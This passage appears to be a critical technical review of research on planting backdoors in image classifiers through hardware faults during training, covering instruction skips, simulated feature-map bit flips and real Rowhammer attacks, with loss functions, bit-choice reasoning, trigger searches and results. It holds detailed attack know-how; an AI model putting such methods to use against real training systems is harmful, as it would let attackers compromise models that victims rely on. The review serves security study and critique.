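The class counts are easier to interpret. Breier and colleagues found that benign models were strongly biased towards 5 and 8, so part of the success rate for these two targets may come from a bias the network would have had without the faults. The convolutional experiment targeted the digit 8, and the control covers only the fully connected network. A convolutional network may have a different bias, but without a control for it, the 8 successes out of 12 are weak evidence that the faults caused them.

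A bias of this kind cannot explain the results for all ten digits. A benign model puts each image into exactly one class, so over any fixed set of images its hit rates for the ten targets must average 10%. It could reach 60% for one target by chance, but not for every digit. In the fully connected network, the favoured class followed the attacker's choice. This is the best evidence that the faults planted the backdoor, and it does not depend on the confidence column.

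The control still does not meet the paper's own definition of a non-trivial attack, which requires the benign model to label the same fooling input differently. Breier and colleagues computed new images from the benign models' weights, so the comparison uses the same type of image but not the same images. The control also does not show how an infected model would classify the unaltered icons. If the model already assigned many of them to the target class, the faults would have made that class its usual output for unfamiliar pictures, and the attacker would hardly need the constraint solver.

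### Larger networks and real faults

Breier and colleagues inserted the faults with their own training code, which could not use a graphics processor. They considered the image networks AlexNet and VGG, with 60 million and 138 million parameters, too slow to train this way, but they expected the attack to work the same way on larger models. Their convolutional results give some reason to doubt this, at least for computing the fooling inputs, because three filters were too many for the solver and the first layer of VGG has 64. Three of the four researchers later worked with Martínez-Mejía and colleagues on large networks, without the constraint solver.

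The number of faults is another obstacle. MNIST contains about 6,000 training images of each digit, so faulting 25 neurons on half of one digit's images takes around 75,000 instruction skips per epoch. Faulting one filter of the convolutional network takes almost 600,000. Real faults would sometimes miss, hit the wrong image or crash the program, which the simulations don't model.

The attack might tolerate some mistimed faults. Suppose the attacker silences the whole layer, but one in ten of the affected images belongs to another class. The best prediction for a silent layer is then 90% for the target class instead of 100%, which would still be a strong backdoor. If the attacker couldn't tell the classes apart and hit images at random, the figure would drop to about 10% and the backdoor would disappear. Timing therefore matters more than hitting every image, but these simulations don't show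 how many errors the attack would tolerate when only some of the neurons are faulted.

Physical experiments have mostly targeted trained models. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier physical fault attacks on neural networks; 15 aimed to cause wrong answers and two aimed to extract the model's parameters. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, cite the training-time attacks as one way to plant a backdoor, but in their own experiment they fired electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip holding the weights of trained models.

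## Simulated instruction skips in large image classifiers

The constraint solver limited *FooBaR* to faults in the first layer of small networks. In *DeepBaR*, Martínez-Mejía and colleagues also simulated the ReLU-skip fault in code, but they computed the fooling inputs by gradient descent. They attacked VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, three widely used networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection.

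They fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet for one or ten epochs, setting every ReLU output in one layer to zero for 90% of the target-class images, compared with 50% in the work by Breier and colleagues. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so the faults affected around 1,170 images per epoch. The larger share is probably less risky here than in training from scratch, because the network can already recognise the target class when the faults begin.

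Martínez-Mejía and colleagues fine-tuned on the original task instead of a new one to compare their results with other work on ImageNet. Their experiments therefore don't show how the backdoor would form while a new output layer is still learning its classes.

### Computing the fooling image

The attacker needs the infected model's weights and program code. The search starts with a copy of an ordinary photograph and runs it through the network as far as the faulted layer. A loss function measures how active that layer is and how much the image has changed. Backpropagation gives the slope of this loss for every pixel value, and the Adam optimiser adjusts the pixels slightly to lower the loss. The search repeats these steps until the model's confidence in the target class exceeds 10% or it reaches 200 iterations.

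Searching for a suitable image by gradient descent works at any depth, because backpropagation can pass through any number of layers. Unlike a constraint solver, however, gradient descent can stop with part of the layer still active, and a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable image exists.

For an original image x and an altered image x′, the loss is

L = Σ_j H(a_j) + 1 − SSIM(x′, x),

where a_j is the output of faulted ReLU j. The function H is the Huber penalty:

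H(a) = a²/2 if a < 0.5, and 0.5(a − 0.25) otherwise.

The penalty is 0.005 for an output of 0.1 and 1.875 for an output of 4. Its slope equals the output a up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 for larger outputs, so a ReLU with an output near zero has little influence on the search, and one with a large output cannot dominate it.

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues compared the Huber penalty with squared and absolute-value penalties on ResNet-50 after one epoch of faults. In the deep layer, the Huber penalty succeeded on 70.35% of images, the squared penalty on 70.10% and the absolute-value penalty on 36.40%. In the early layer, the figures were 7.18%, 6.42% and 0.10%. The Huber penalty limits the influence of very active ReLUs, but this made almost no difference compared with the squared penalty. Using a penalty that flattens out near zero helped much more. The absolute value has the same slope everywhere,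 so thousands of nearly inactive ReLUs influence the image as much as the active ones, which may explain why it did so badly.

The second part of the loss uses the structural similarity index, SSIM, which compares two images in small windows that slide across them. For each window it multiplies a comparison of brightness, one of contrast and one of structure. The usual formula combines them as

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)),

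where μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² its variance, σ_xy the covariance between the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

SSIM drops much more for some kinds of change than for others. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and the usual constants, raising the brightness of a whole window from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the score only to about 0.98. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 lowers it to about 0.89 in a textured window whose own standard deviation is 0.1, but to about 0.40 in a smooth one with a standard deviation of 0.02. The penalty therefore steers the search away from adding noise to clear skies and blank walls, where people would notice it most.

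At the start, the similarity term has no effect because the two images are identical, so SSIM is at its maximum and its slope is zero. The term also stays between 0 and 2, while the Huber penalties add up over a whole layer. If 10,000 ReLUs each output 1, they contribute 3,750. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues note that the two terms reach a similar scale only as the search progresses, so the search first concentrates on pushing the layer's outputs toward zero.

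The loss sets no hard limit on how much a pixel's value may change. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues describe the changes as hardly perceptible, but they support this with sample images and report no SSIM scores for the finished images. The samples look far more natural than the noisy icons in *FooBaR*.

### Success rates on photographs and paintings

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues chose great grey owl, goose and French bulldog as target classes. They faulted an early, a middle and a deep layer in VGG-19 and ResNet-50, each in a separate model, and only the final ReLU layer in DenseNet-121. They then tried to turn about 3,000 photographs, roughly three from each of the other 999 classes, into fooling images for each infected model. They repeated the search with 1,000 paintings to represent an attacker who has no images like those in the training data.

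The table gives the average attack success rate over the three targets, with the share of images that also exceeded 10% confidence in brackets.

| Network | Epochs with faults | Layer | Photographs | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1 | Early | 6.94% (5.63%) | 37.43% (33.10%) |
| VGG-19 | 1 | Middle | 45.96% (37.07%) | 60.37% (51.70%) |
| VGG-19 | 1 | Deep | 98.30% (97.06%) | 99.70% (98.73%) |
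| ResNet-50 | 1 | Early | 7.18% (7.16%) | 6.30% (6.30%) |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | Middle | 46.39% (44.80%) | 49.30% (48.37%) |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | Deep | 70.35% (46.46%) | 58.00% (30.77%) |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | Early | 13.89% (13.75%) | 12.40% (12.30%) |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | Middle | 77.87% (75.54%) | 85.47% (83.90%) |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | Deep | 97.94% (90.72%) | 97.90% (89.30%) |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | Deep | 3.80% (0%) | 3.4% (0%) |
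| DenseNet-121 | 10 | Deep | 88.94% (0%) | 93.87% (0%) |

The paper's text gives 82.25% for ResNet-50 after ten epochs, but its results table gives 97.94% for the deep layer. The introduction and a second table also give 97.94%, so the lower figure is probably left over from an earlier draft.

These averages use thousands of images per model, so the random choice of photographs hardly affects them. The choice of layers and target classes could affect them much more, because each average comes from only three target classes and one layer at each depth.

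A confidence threshold of 10% is low compared with the 95% and 97% averages in *FooBaR*'s convolutional experiment, but it is a hundred times the 0.1% each class would get if the model spread its probability evenly over 1,000 classes. The search stops once it passes the threshold, so the results don't show how confident the models could have become with more searching.

Paintings worked about as well as photographs in most cases, so the attacker doesn't need images from the training data to use the backdoor. The exception was the early layer of VGG-19, where 37% of paintings worked but only 7% of photographs did. Perhaps paintings are easier to alter in the required way, or perhaps the infected model already put many unfamiliar images into the target class. A test on the unaltered paintings would have distinguished these explanations, but the paper reports none.

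Clean accuracy changed little in VGG-19, from 72.38% to 72.33%. (The text gives 73.329% for the infected model, probably a misprint for 72.329%.) ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 74.47% after one epoch and was 75.18% after ten. DenseNet-121's fell from 74.43% to 73.46%, then reached 74.47%. The benign models in this comparison are the downloaded networks without fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning itself may account for some of the drop.

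These averages barely reflect how a model performs on the target class. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class, so a model that failed on every owl would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Breier and colleagues checked each digit separately. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues faulted a larger share of the target class but report only overall accuracy, so an owner who tested the owls separately might still notice something wrong.

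### Why later layers work better

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues compared depths in two networks, and in both, success rose towards the end of the network. They do not explain the pattern, but layer size may be one reason. The search can adjust 150,528 values in an input image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. The first layer of VGG-19 has 64 filters and about 3.2 million ReLUs, or about 21 per adjustable value. The last convolutional layer has about 100,000 ReLUs, fewer than one per value.

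Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, which every photograph contains, so silencing all of these filters would mean erasing most of the picture. Later filters respond to larger and more specific patterns. Adversarial examples show that small changes to many pixels can disrupt these patterns without a person noticing any difference in the picture.

Both reasons concern the search for an image, but the attack could also fail because training created too weak an association. The ResNet-50 results suggest that this mattered in the middle layer, where nine more epochs of faults raised the success rate from 46% to 78% with the same search method. In the early layer, the extra epochs raised it only from 7% to 14%, which suggests that the search was the main obstacle there. One could test the association directly by forcing the layer to zero in the finished model and checking whether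 the model outputs the target class. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues don't report such a test or say how close to zero their fooling images brought the layers.

The researchers offer two hypotheses for why ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 were harder to attack than the shallower VGG-19. The first is that the many connections in DenseNet-121, where layers receive the outputs of several earlier ones, store more complex knowledge and make the network more resistant. But they simulated the fault in this network's final ReLU layer, and no connection carries information around that layer to the output.

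The second hypothesis is that deeper networks contain more dead ReLUs. A skipped instruction changes nothing in a dead ReLU, so the attack would have less effect. This is possible, but Martínez-Mejía and colleagues did not count the dead ReLUs in any of the three networks, and they point out that the designers of both networks took steps against a related problem with training deep networks. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why ten epochs were enough to bring ResNet-50 almost level with VGG-19.

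### Why DenseNet-121 stayed below 10% confidence

After ten epochs, DenseNet-121 put 88.94% of the altered photographs into the target class, but never with more than 10% confidence. The layers after the fault offer a simpler explanation than either hypothesis. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.densenet*, from the software library that supplied the trained networks, shows that the network averages the outputs of the final ReLU layer, then computes the class scores in a single layer. If every ReLU outputs zero, the averages are also zero, and the scores are just that last layer's 1,000 biases.

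Suppose the other 999 biases are equal. The target's bias must then be about 4.7 higher than the rest to give it a probability of 10%, since

e^4.71 / (e^4.71 + 999) ≈ 0.10.

The reported training settings don't allow such a large rise. The gradient is averaged over batches of 64 images, and the learning rate is 0.001. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, multiplies the total effect by ten. One faulted image can therefore raise the target's bias by at most 0.001 × 10 / 64, or about 0.00016. With 1,170 faulted images per epoch, the bias can rise by at most about 0.18 after one epoch and 1.8 after ten. The actual rise would be smaller because the learning rate decreased during training.

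A lead of 1.8 gives the target a probability of 0.6%. That can be enough to make it the most likely of 1,000 classes, but a system that ignores answers below 10% confidence would reject all of these attacks. After one epoch, a rise of 0.18 may be smaller than the existing differences between the biases, which would explain the success rate of 3.80%. This calculation fits both results, though it doesn't appear in *DeepBaR*.

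VGG-19 has three fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer. When the convolutional layer outputs only zeros, the biases of the first fully connected layer can still activate some of its neurons, and training can adjust the weights leading out of those neurons to produce the target class. This may be why one epoch was enough for VGG-19, even with a learning rate ten times lower. If so, DenseNet-121 might have been easier to attack at an earlier layer, where more trainable weights would come after the fault.

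### How much the faults contributed

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues don't report how many of their fooling images met their criterion for "successful validation", which requires the benign model to classify the altered image as it did the original.

The omission matters because an attacker who has the weights can fool these networks without any faults. In *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested unfaulted versions of the same three networks with the same three target classes. They used projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to favour the target class and cuts back any change that exceeds a set limit. With the weights known, it succeeded on 99.92% of images for VGG-19 and 99.86% for each of the other two. A related method with momentum reached 100% on all three. The best results in *DeepBaR* are slightly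 lower.

Unlike these methods, the search in *DeepBaR* uses a loss that rewards silence in a layer and does not depend on the target class (owl, goose or bulldog). The target only affects when the search stops. On a benign model, a fully silenced layer would favour the same default class whichever target the attacker chose. Even if that default were the owl for every image, the success rate would be 100% for the owl and zero for the other two targets, an average of 33%.

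The averages of 98.30%, 97.94% and 88.94% in the deep layers are far above that. The stopping rule could raise the benign rate somewhat, because an image might pass through several classes during the search and stop at the right moment. The rule cannot have had this effect on DenseNet-121, where no successful image passed the threshold. The faults therefore very probably caused most of the success in deep layers. They may not have caused the rates of 7% to 14% in early layers, since a benign model that favoured one of the three targets could produce those too.

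Testing the trigger on a network trained without the instruction skips would have settled the matter. Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues ran a similar control in *DeepVenom*, which uses bit flips in memory to plant the backdoor. In one network, their trigger worked 58.6% of the time without the bit flips.

The backdoor is probably real, but it's unclear what an attacker would gain from it. Someone who already has the weights can fool the model with projected gradient descent, without the difficulty of faulting the training. The backdoor would be worth the effort if it needed smaller changes to the image or less knowledge of the model, but *DeepBaR* contains no measurements that show either advantage.

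### The comparison with other attacks

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues compare their results with Cai and colleagues' *DeepVenom* and with Wang and colleagues' method. Their table wrongly lists *DeepVenom* as an attack that tampers with the training data. Cai and colleagues flip bits in the weights and leave the data clean.

The *DeepBaR* paper lists success rates of 97.40% and 97.00% for the attack by Cai and colleagues, which match their results on the attacker's own practice models. On the victims' models, their attack had success rates of 98.8% and 99.8%, higher than the 98.30% and 97.94% for *DeepBaR*. This undercuts the claim that *DeepBaR* is the more successful attack. However, ranking the two attacks means little, because those victims' models classified traffic signs and satellite images into far fewer than 1,000 classes.

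The table lists success rates for Wang and colleagues' method of 99.33% on VGG-19 and 99.16% on the other two networks. These rates are all higher than *DeepBaR*'s, yet Martínez-Mejía and colleagues conclude that their approach is more successful than the best targeted adversarial techniques. Wang and colleagues also designed their method for a harder problem, fooling a network whose weights the attacker doesn't know. Images they computed with VGG-19 fooled DenseNet-121 in 95.13% of cases. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues didn't test whether their fooling images work on models other than the one used to compute them.

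The table also lists fewer queries for *DeepBaR*, 200 against more than 1,000 for Wang and colleagues and "thousands" for *DeepVenom*. *DeepBaR* reports this saving as a factor of at least 5 in its discussion and 50 in its conclusion. But the 200 queries are iterations of a search that uses the model's weights, and each iteration yields the slope for all 150,528 pixel values at once.

A closed model, which the attacker can use but not inspect, returns at most a list of class probabilities per query. Estimating the slopes that backpropagation computes in one iteration would take more than 150,000 queries if the attacker changed one value at a time. More efficient attacks on closed models exist, but none can get the same information from a single query. An attacker who has the weights can run all 200 iterations on their own computer and send the victim only the finished image. The iterations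 therefore take computing time rather than queries to the victim's model, and a detector that looks for suspicious numbers of queries would find nothing.

*DeepBaR* lets an attacker compute fooling images without access to the training dataset, as the results with paintings confirm. During training, however, the attacker must observe the training images to time the faults, so the table's statement that the attack requires no access to the dataset is only partly true.

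*DeepBaR* appears to have no revised version or independent replication as of December 2026. The physical experiments by Hommes and colleagues used smaller image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they don't test whether real faults during training could produce these results in networks of this size.

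## Simulated memory faults in feature maps

In *FooBaR* and *DeepBaR*, the attacker skips instructions during training and later needs some or all of the model's weights to compute each fooling input. *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (Cai, Zhang and Yao, 2022) instead proposed flipping bits in the memory that holds feature maps. This attacker never needs the weights. After training, the attacker queries the model to find one small patch, a conventional trigger, and pastes it onto any image.

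The victim in this scenario trains a network on a rented machine, controls the whole process and uses clean data. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine and knows part of the network's architecture, but has no prior knowledge of the training data.

In *FooBaR*, released in September 2021, Breier and colleagues claim the first fault attack on training that an attacker can exploit after deployment without further faults. Cai and colleagues, whose 2022 paper doesn't cite *FooBaR*, claim the first study of backdoors planted during training through hardware faults in memory. Both claims can be true, because Breier and colleagues simulated only skipped instructions and mentioned Rowhammer as one of several ways to disturb the hardware. In their related work, Martínez-Mejía and colleagues name *FooBaR* and *DeepVenom* as the only attacks of this kind and omit Cai and colleagues'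 feature-map study.

### What the network learns

In each batch, the attacker picks one image of the target class. After the computer stores that image's feature map at a chosen layer, the attacker flips one bit in each channel, the part of the map that a single filter produces. The network then makes its prediction from the altered values, and training compares that prediction with the image's correct label, which is the target class. Over many batches, the network can learn to associate the altered values with that class.

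Correct labels make the link between the altered values and the target class harder to learn. The rest of the feature map still shows a normal image of that class, so the network can often get the answer right while ignoring the altered values. Hommes and colleagues overwrote a single feature-map value in 10% of the training samples and relabelled those samples as the target class, so ignoring the altered value would usually give the wrong answer. In their tests on handwritten digits, the altered value then produced the target class 100% of the time. A network can therefore learn to respond to a single changed value, at least when the altered samples are relabelled.

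Later training could also erase what the network learns from a fault. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the intermediate values of small language models during 1% of training steps. Many of these faults raised the loss sharply, but later updates largely undid the damage. Faults in the values that steer the attention mechanism caused smaller disturbances that lasted longer. Unlike these random faults, the faults in the backdoor attack hit roughly the same place in the feature map, always for the same class, from the first epoch to the last, so their effects can add up.

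### Choosing the bit

A 32-bit number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 bits for the fraction. The computer stores the exponent with 127 added to it, so 0.05, which is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, has a stored exponent of 122, or 01111010 in binary. Counting exponent bits from zero at the low end, flipping bit *j* multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if it was 1. Xia and colleagues give this rule for a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits. For 0.05, the eight possible flips have these results:

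| Exponent bit | Flip | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 → 1 | × 2 | 0.1 |
| Second lowest | 1 → 0 | ÷ 4 | 0.0125 |
| Third lowest | 0 → 1 | × 16 | 0.8 |
| Fourth lowest | 1 → 0 | ÷ 256 | 0.0002 |
| Fifth lowest | 1 → 0 | ÷ 65,536 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sixth lowest | 1 → 0 | ÷ 2³² | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Seventh lowest | 1 → 0 | ÷ 2⁶⁴ | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Highest | 0 → 1 | × 2¹²⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |

Cai and colleagues observed that most feature-map values lie between −1 and 1. Flipping the sign bit or a fraction bit changes such values only slightly, so they looked for exponent bits they could flip from 0 to 1. The value 0.05 has three such bits. Flipping the lowest gives 0.1, which an ordinary image could easily produce in the same place, so the network has little distinctive to learn.

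Flipping the highest bit ruins the training. The format cannot hold numbers above about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a few multiplications and additions involving 1.7 × 10³⁷ can overflow to infinity. *V-ABFT* (2026), a paper on catching errors in matrix multiplication, describes how infinities and invalid results from a single exponent flip can spread through an entire model. Even if training succeeded, the backdoor would be useless, because the attacker must later use an image to produce a similar value, and no image makes a normal filter output 10³⁷.

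The third lowest bit gives 0.8, which is unusual for an activation that was 0.05 but still within the range that images can produce. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much more the network learns from the larger value. Under plain gradient descent, an activation in a layer that feeds softmax directly contributes to each update in proportion to its square, so doubling it quadruples its contribution and multiplying it by 16 makes the contribution 256 times as large. The highest bit gives a value whose square is too large for the format. The real ratios would differ because Cai and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight.

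The paper describes the chosen bit as the sixth in the exponent, without specifying from which end. It must be the sixth from the top, which is the third lowest. The sixth from the bottom is already 1 for every number between about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2, so it could hardly ever turn from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the bit by trial and report no results for the others. In *DeepVenom*, their later work on weights, they also found that flipping the highest exponent bit broke training, and they chose the three lowest.

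Even the third lowest bit is 0 only for some values, including numbers from about 0.008 up to 0.125, which a flip moves into the range from 0.125 to 2. For numbers from 0.125 up to 2 the bit is already 1, so a memory cell that can only turn 0 into 1 doesn't change them. Flipping the bit in an exact zero yields about 10⁻³⁷, which makes no practical difference. A flip from 0 to 1 therefore never raises a value from below 2 to above it, which helps explain why training survives. It also means that many attempted flips probably changed nothing, and Cai and colleagues don't report how many took effect.

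### Where the trigger must lie

Each value in a feature map depends on only part of the image, its receptive field. In the first layer of a network with 3 × 3 filters, a value depends on 3 × 3 pixels. A value in the second such layer depends on 3 × 3 values of the first, which together cover 5 × 5 pixels. A pooling step that keeps the largest of every 2 × 2 values widens the field to 6 × 6 pixels and halves the resolution. The next 3 × 3 layer therefore widens the field by four pixels instead of two, to 10 × 10.

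Pixels outside the receptive field of a value in the feature map cannot affect that value. If the attacker altered a value in the top left corner of the feature map during training, only a trigger in the top left corner of the image can reproduce the change. A trigger that covers the whole receptive field determines the value regardless of the rest of the image, so one patch can work on many different images.

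Very early layers have small receptive fields, which give the attacker few pixels to work with. In later layers, the receptive field extends beyond the trigger, and the surrounding image interferes. Cai and colleagues recommend attacking the latest layer whose receptive field still fits inside the trigger. They attacked one of the first three layers in every network.

### Finding the trigger by querying the model

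The attacker knows where the trigger must go but not what it should look like, because the faults changed a feature map and not an image. To find the pattern, Cai and colleagues adapted a method for attacking closed models that relies only on the models' outputs. The search starts from a black image. For the first pixel of the trigger region, the attacker submits one copy of the image with that pixel black and one with it white, and keeps the color that gives the target class higher confidence. The attacker repeats this for each remaining pixel, and goes through the whole region three times.

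Repeating the search matters because the best value for one pixel can depend on another. Suppose a trigger has two pixels, and the model's confidence in the target class is 10% if both are black, 8% if only the first is white, 12% if only the second is white and 60% if both are white. In the first pass, the search leaves the first pixel black, since 10% is higher than 8%, and turns the second white. In the second pass, turning the first pixel white raises the confidence from 12% to 60%. If the confidence with only the second pixel white had been 9%, the search would have kept both pixels black and missed the better pattern.

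A trigger of 22 × 22 pixels has 484 positions, so three passes take 2,904 queries. The same search over a whole image of 224 × 224 pixels would take about 301,000. The attacker could skip about half of the queries, because one of the two copies is always identical to the current image, whose score is already known. The model must return its confidence in the target class, because most single-pixel changes would not change the winning class.

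The search looks for any pattern that raises the target's confidence, without checking whether the pattern recreates the altered feature map, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the trigger works by imitating the fault. Cai and colleagues do not report what the trigger does to the values they flipped.

### Results

The researchers tested five combinations of network and dataset. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes, and SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for ten epochs in batches of 64 images, altering one image's feature map per batch. The trigger covered 0.97% of the image, which fits an image size of 224 × 224, so they apparently enlarged the 32 × 32 originals. At the original size, the trigger would be only about three pixels wide.

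| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 92.9% | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 90.8% | 0.2 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SqueezeNet | 85.0% | 2.8 | 100.0% |
| SVHN | VGG13 | 94.2% | 0.2 | 100.0% |
| SVHN | ResNet18 | 95.1% | −0.1 | 100.0% |

Cai and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 0.60 percentage points, almost all of it from SqueezeNet. They suggest that SqueezeNet lost more accuracy because it is so small, with 0.5 million parameters against 11 million in the next smallest network. But it was the only small network tested, so its unusual design could equally be the reason. They report no accuracy for individual classes, so it is unclear whether the target class lost the most.

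The attack needs relatively few altered images. A CIFAR-10 batch contains about six images of the target class on average, so altering one per batch affects about 16% of them, compared with 50% in *FooBaR* and 90% in *DeepBaR*. In a further test on VGG16, the network still learned the backdoor when Cai and colleagues attacked only 10% of the batches. They altered about 78 images per epoch, or 1.6% of the target class, but this still takes about 5,000 bit flips per epoch in a layer with 64 channels.

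The control is better than those in *FooBaR* and *DeepBaR*. Cai and colleagues also searched for a trigger on a benign model, trained without faults, which is a stricter test than reusing the infected model's trigger. The benign model's trigger succeeded less than 25% of the time. A trigger with no effect would score about 10% on ten equally common classes if the count included images already in the target class, so the search does find some weakness in a benign model. The gap between 25% and the infected model's rate of nearly 100% is strong evidence that the faults planted a backdoor. But the paper plots this control only for VGG16, and a more powerful search might have found a better trigger for the benign model.

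### What the simulation assumes

Cai and colleagues simulated Rowhammer rather than carrying it out during training. Because Rowhammer typically flips only one bit in a 4-kilobyte page of memory, they limited the simulation to one flip per page. Each channel occupies more than one page.

The researchers also tested real DDR3 memory modules for cells that flip. Their default attack flips a bit at the same position in every channel, which requires dozens of pages with a weak cell at the same offset. The less vulnerable modules may not have that many, so they repeated the attack on VGG16 and AlexNet with up to 64 different offsets and found almost the same success rates. They attribute this to most of the affected receptive fields still lying within the trigger. This explanation is plausible for VGG16, since a 5 × 5 field fits into a 22 × 22 trigger in 324 positions. It is less convincing for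 AlexNet, whose first filters cover 11 × 11 pixels and move four pixels at a time. At most 16 of their positions fit entirely inside the trigger, so if each offset corresponded to a different position, most of the 64 fields could overlap the trigger only partly.

The assumption about labels is harder to meet. The attacker must alter the feature maps of images from one class, but starts with no knowledge of the training data. The paper gives no method for telling which of the 64 images in a batch belong to that class. As with instruction skips, faults on randomly chosen images would plant no backdoor.

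The attacker must also time the flips to happen after the computer stores the feature map and before the next layer reads it, and must repeat them for a new map in every attacked batch. *DeepVenom* describes how PyTorch allocates and frees memory buffers within each training iteration but keeps the weights in the same place throughout.

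## Rowhammer carried out on real memory during fine-tuning

In *DeepVenom* (2024), Cai and colleagues used Rowhammer on real computers with DDR3 and DDR4 memory to flip bits in the weights of networks while a victim fine-tuned them. Weights are an easier target for Rowhammer than short-lived feature maps because they don't move in memory during training.

In this scenario, the victim downloads a public network from a trustworthy source, replaces its last layer and fine-tunes all the layers on clean data, using a CPU. The attacker runs an unprivileged program on the same machine, for example in a cloud. They know which public network the victim started from and what task it is for, have 5% of the victim's data, and can roughly track the training's progress. They cannot see the victim's weights and don't know the learning rate or how long the training will last.

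Here the flipped bits themselves make the network respond to a trigger, and the backdoor survives if later training leaves that response intact. In the simulated attacks, the network instead learned the backdoor from images of the target class that the faults had hit. The Rowhammer attacker therefore doesn't need to tell the victim's images apart, which was the hardest requirement in the feature-map study. A flipped weight also affects every later image, so a few dozen flips can be enough for the whole attack, instead of thousands per epoch.

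### Why earlier bit-flip attacks fail during training

Attacks on finished models use the known weights to calculate which bits to flip. During fine-tuning, the weights change after every batch, and the new last layer starts from random weights that the attacker never sees. The attacker can look for suitable bits in their own fine-tuned copy of the public network, but the same flips must also work in the victim's copy. Researchers had often shown that adversarial images carry over from one network to another, but according to Cai and colleagues, nobody had studied whether changes to weights do. Even if the flips work at first, further training on clean data may erase their effect, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

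To show that these obstacles are real, Cai and colleagues adapted two attacks on finished models: the trigger attack by Rakin and colleagues, and ProFlip, a later attack that needs fewer flips. They chose the bits on a local copy and flipped them in the victim's model at the end of fine-tuning, when little training remained that could erase the backdoor. The attacks succeeded on 93% to 98% of images on the local copies, but on only 2.2% and 1.4% on a victim's vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches.

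On ResNet18, the attacks' success rates on the victim model were 48.3% for the older attack and 57.6% for ProFlip. But the triggers alone, without any flips, reached 51.1% and 44.6%, so the flips added 13 points for ProFlip and nothing for the older attack. Many of the victim's bits already had the value the attacker wanted to write, so only 51% to 60% of the attempted flips changed anything, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing each bit at random.

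### Choosing the neurons, the trigger and the bits

*DeepVenom* gets around the unknown last layer by targeting the neurons just before it. The attacker runs their sample of the data through the local copy and averages the outputs of these neurons, once for images of the target class and once for all other images. Subtracting the second average from the first gives

Φ_r = Φ_target − Φ_other.

The neurons with the largest differences are the signature neurons. Suppose four neurons have average outputs of 2.0, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.9 for the target class, and 0.4, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.1 for the other classes. The differences are 1.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the first and fourth neurons are the best choice. The third is very active for the target class, but almost as active for the other classes. In the experiments, the attack used between 20 and 100 signature neurons, depending on the network.

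Both copies started as the same public network, so the victim's last layer has to learn to recognise the target class from much the same features. Activity in the signature neurons should therefore count in favour of the target class, whatever exact weights the last layer learns.

Next, the attacker computes a trigger that activates these neurons. The trigger is a patch in one corner of the image, so a triggered image is

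x* = x ∘ (1 − τ) + δ ∘ τ,

where x is an ordinary image, δ holds the pixel values of the patch, and the mask τ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The attacker adjusts δ by gradient descent to minimise

ℓ_δ = L(f(x*)_Γ, c).

Here f(x*)_Γ stands for the outputs of the signature neurons on the triggered image, and c is the highest average output that any of these neurons has for real images of the target class. The loss L measures how far the outputs are from c.

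The trigger alone usually isn't enough, so the attacker looks for weight bits that strengthen its effect. The loss for this search is

ℓ_B = L(f(x*)_Γ, c) + λ · L(f(x), y).

The first term again falls as triggered images activate the signature neurons more strongly. The second rises when the network misclassifies ordinary images x, whose correct labels are y. This steers the search away from flips that would lower clean accuracy. Cai and colleagues set λ to 1, weighting the two terms equally.

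A large network has too many weights for the attacker to try every bit, so they estimate how much each flip would change the loss by multiplying the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight by the change Δw that the flip would cause. If a flip would raise a weight by 0.15 and the gradient is −2, the loss should fall by about 0.3. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a bit flip can cause a large one. The attacker therefore shortlists the ten most promising bits in each layer, flips each in turn in the local copy, and keeps the flip that gives the lowest loss. They repeat this search until the network classifies at least 97% of triggered images as the target class or the round reaches 20 flips.

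### Why only the lowest exponent bits

The search considers only the three lowest exponent bits of each weight. A suitable bit must be one that fine-tuning rarely changes, because otherwise the attacker cannot predict its value in the victim's copy. Flipping the bit must also change the weight noticeably without ruining the network.

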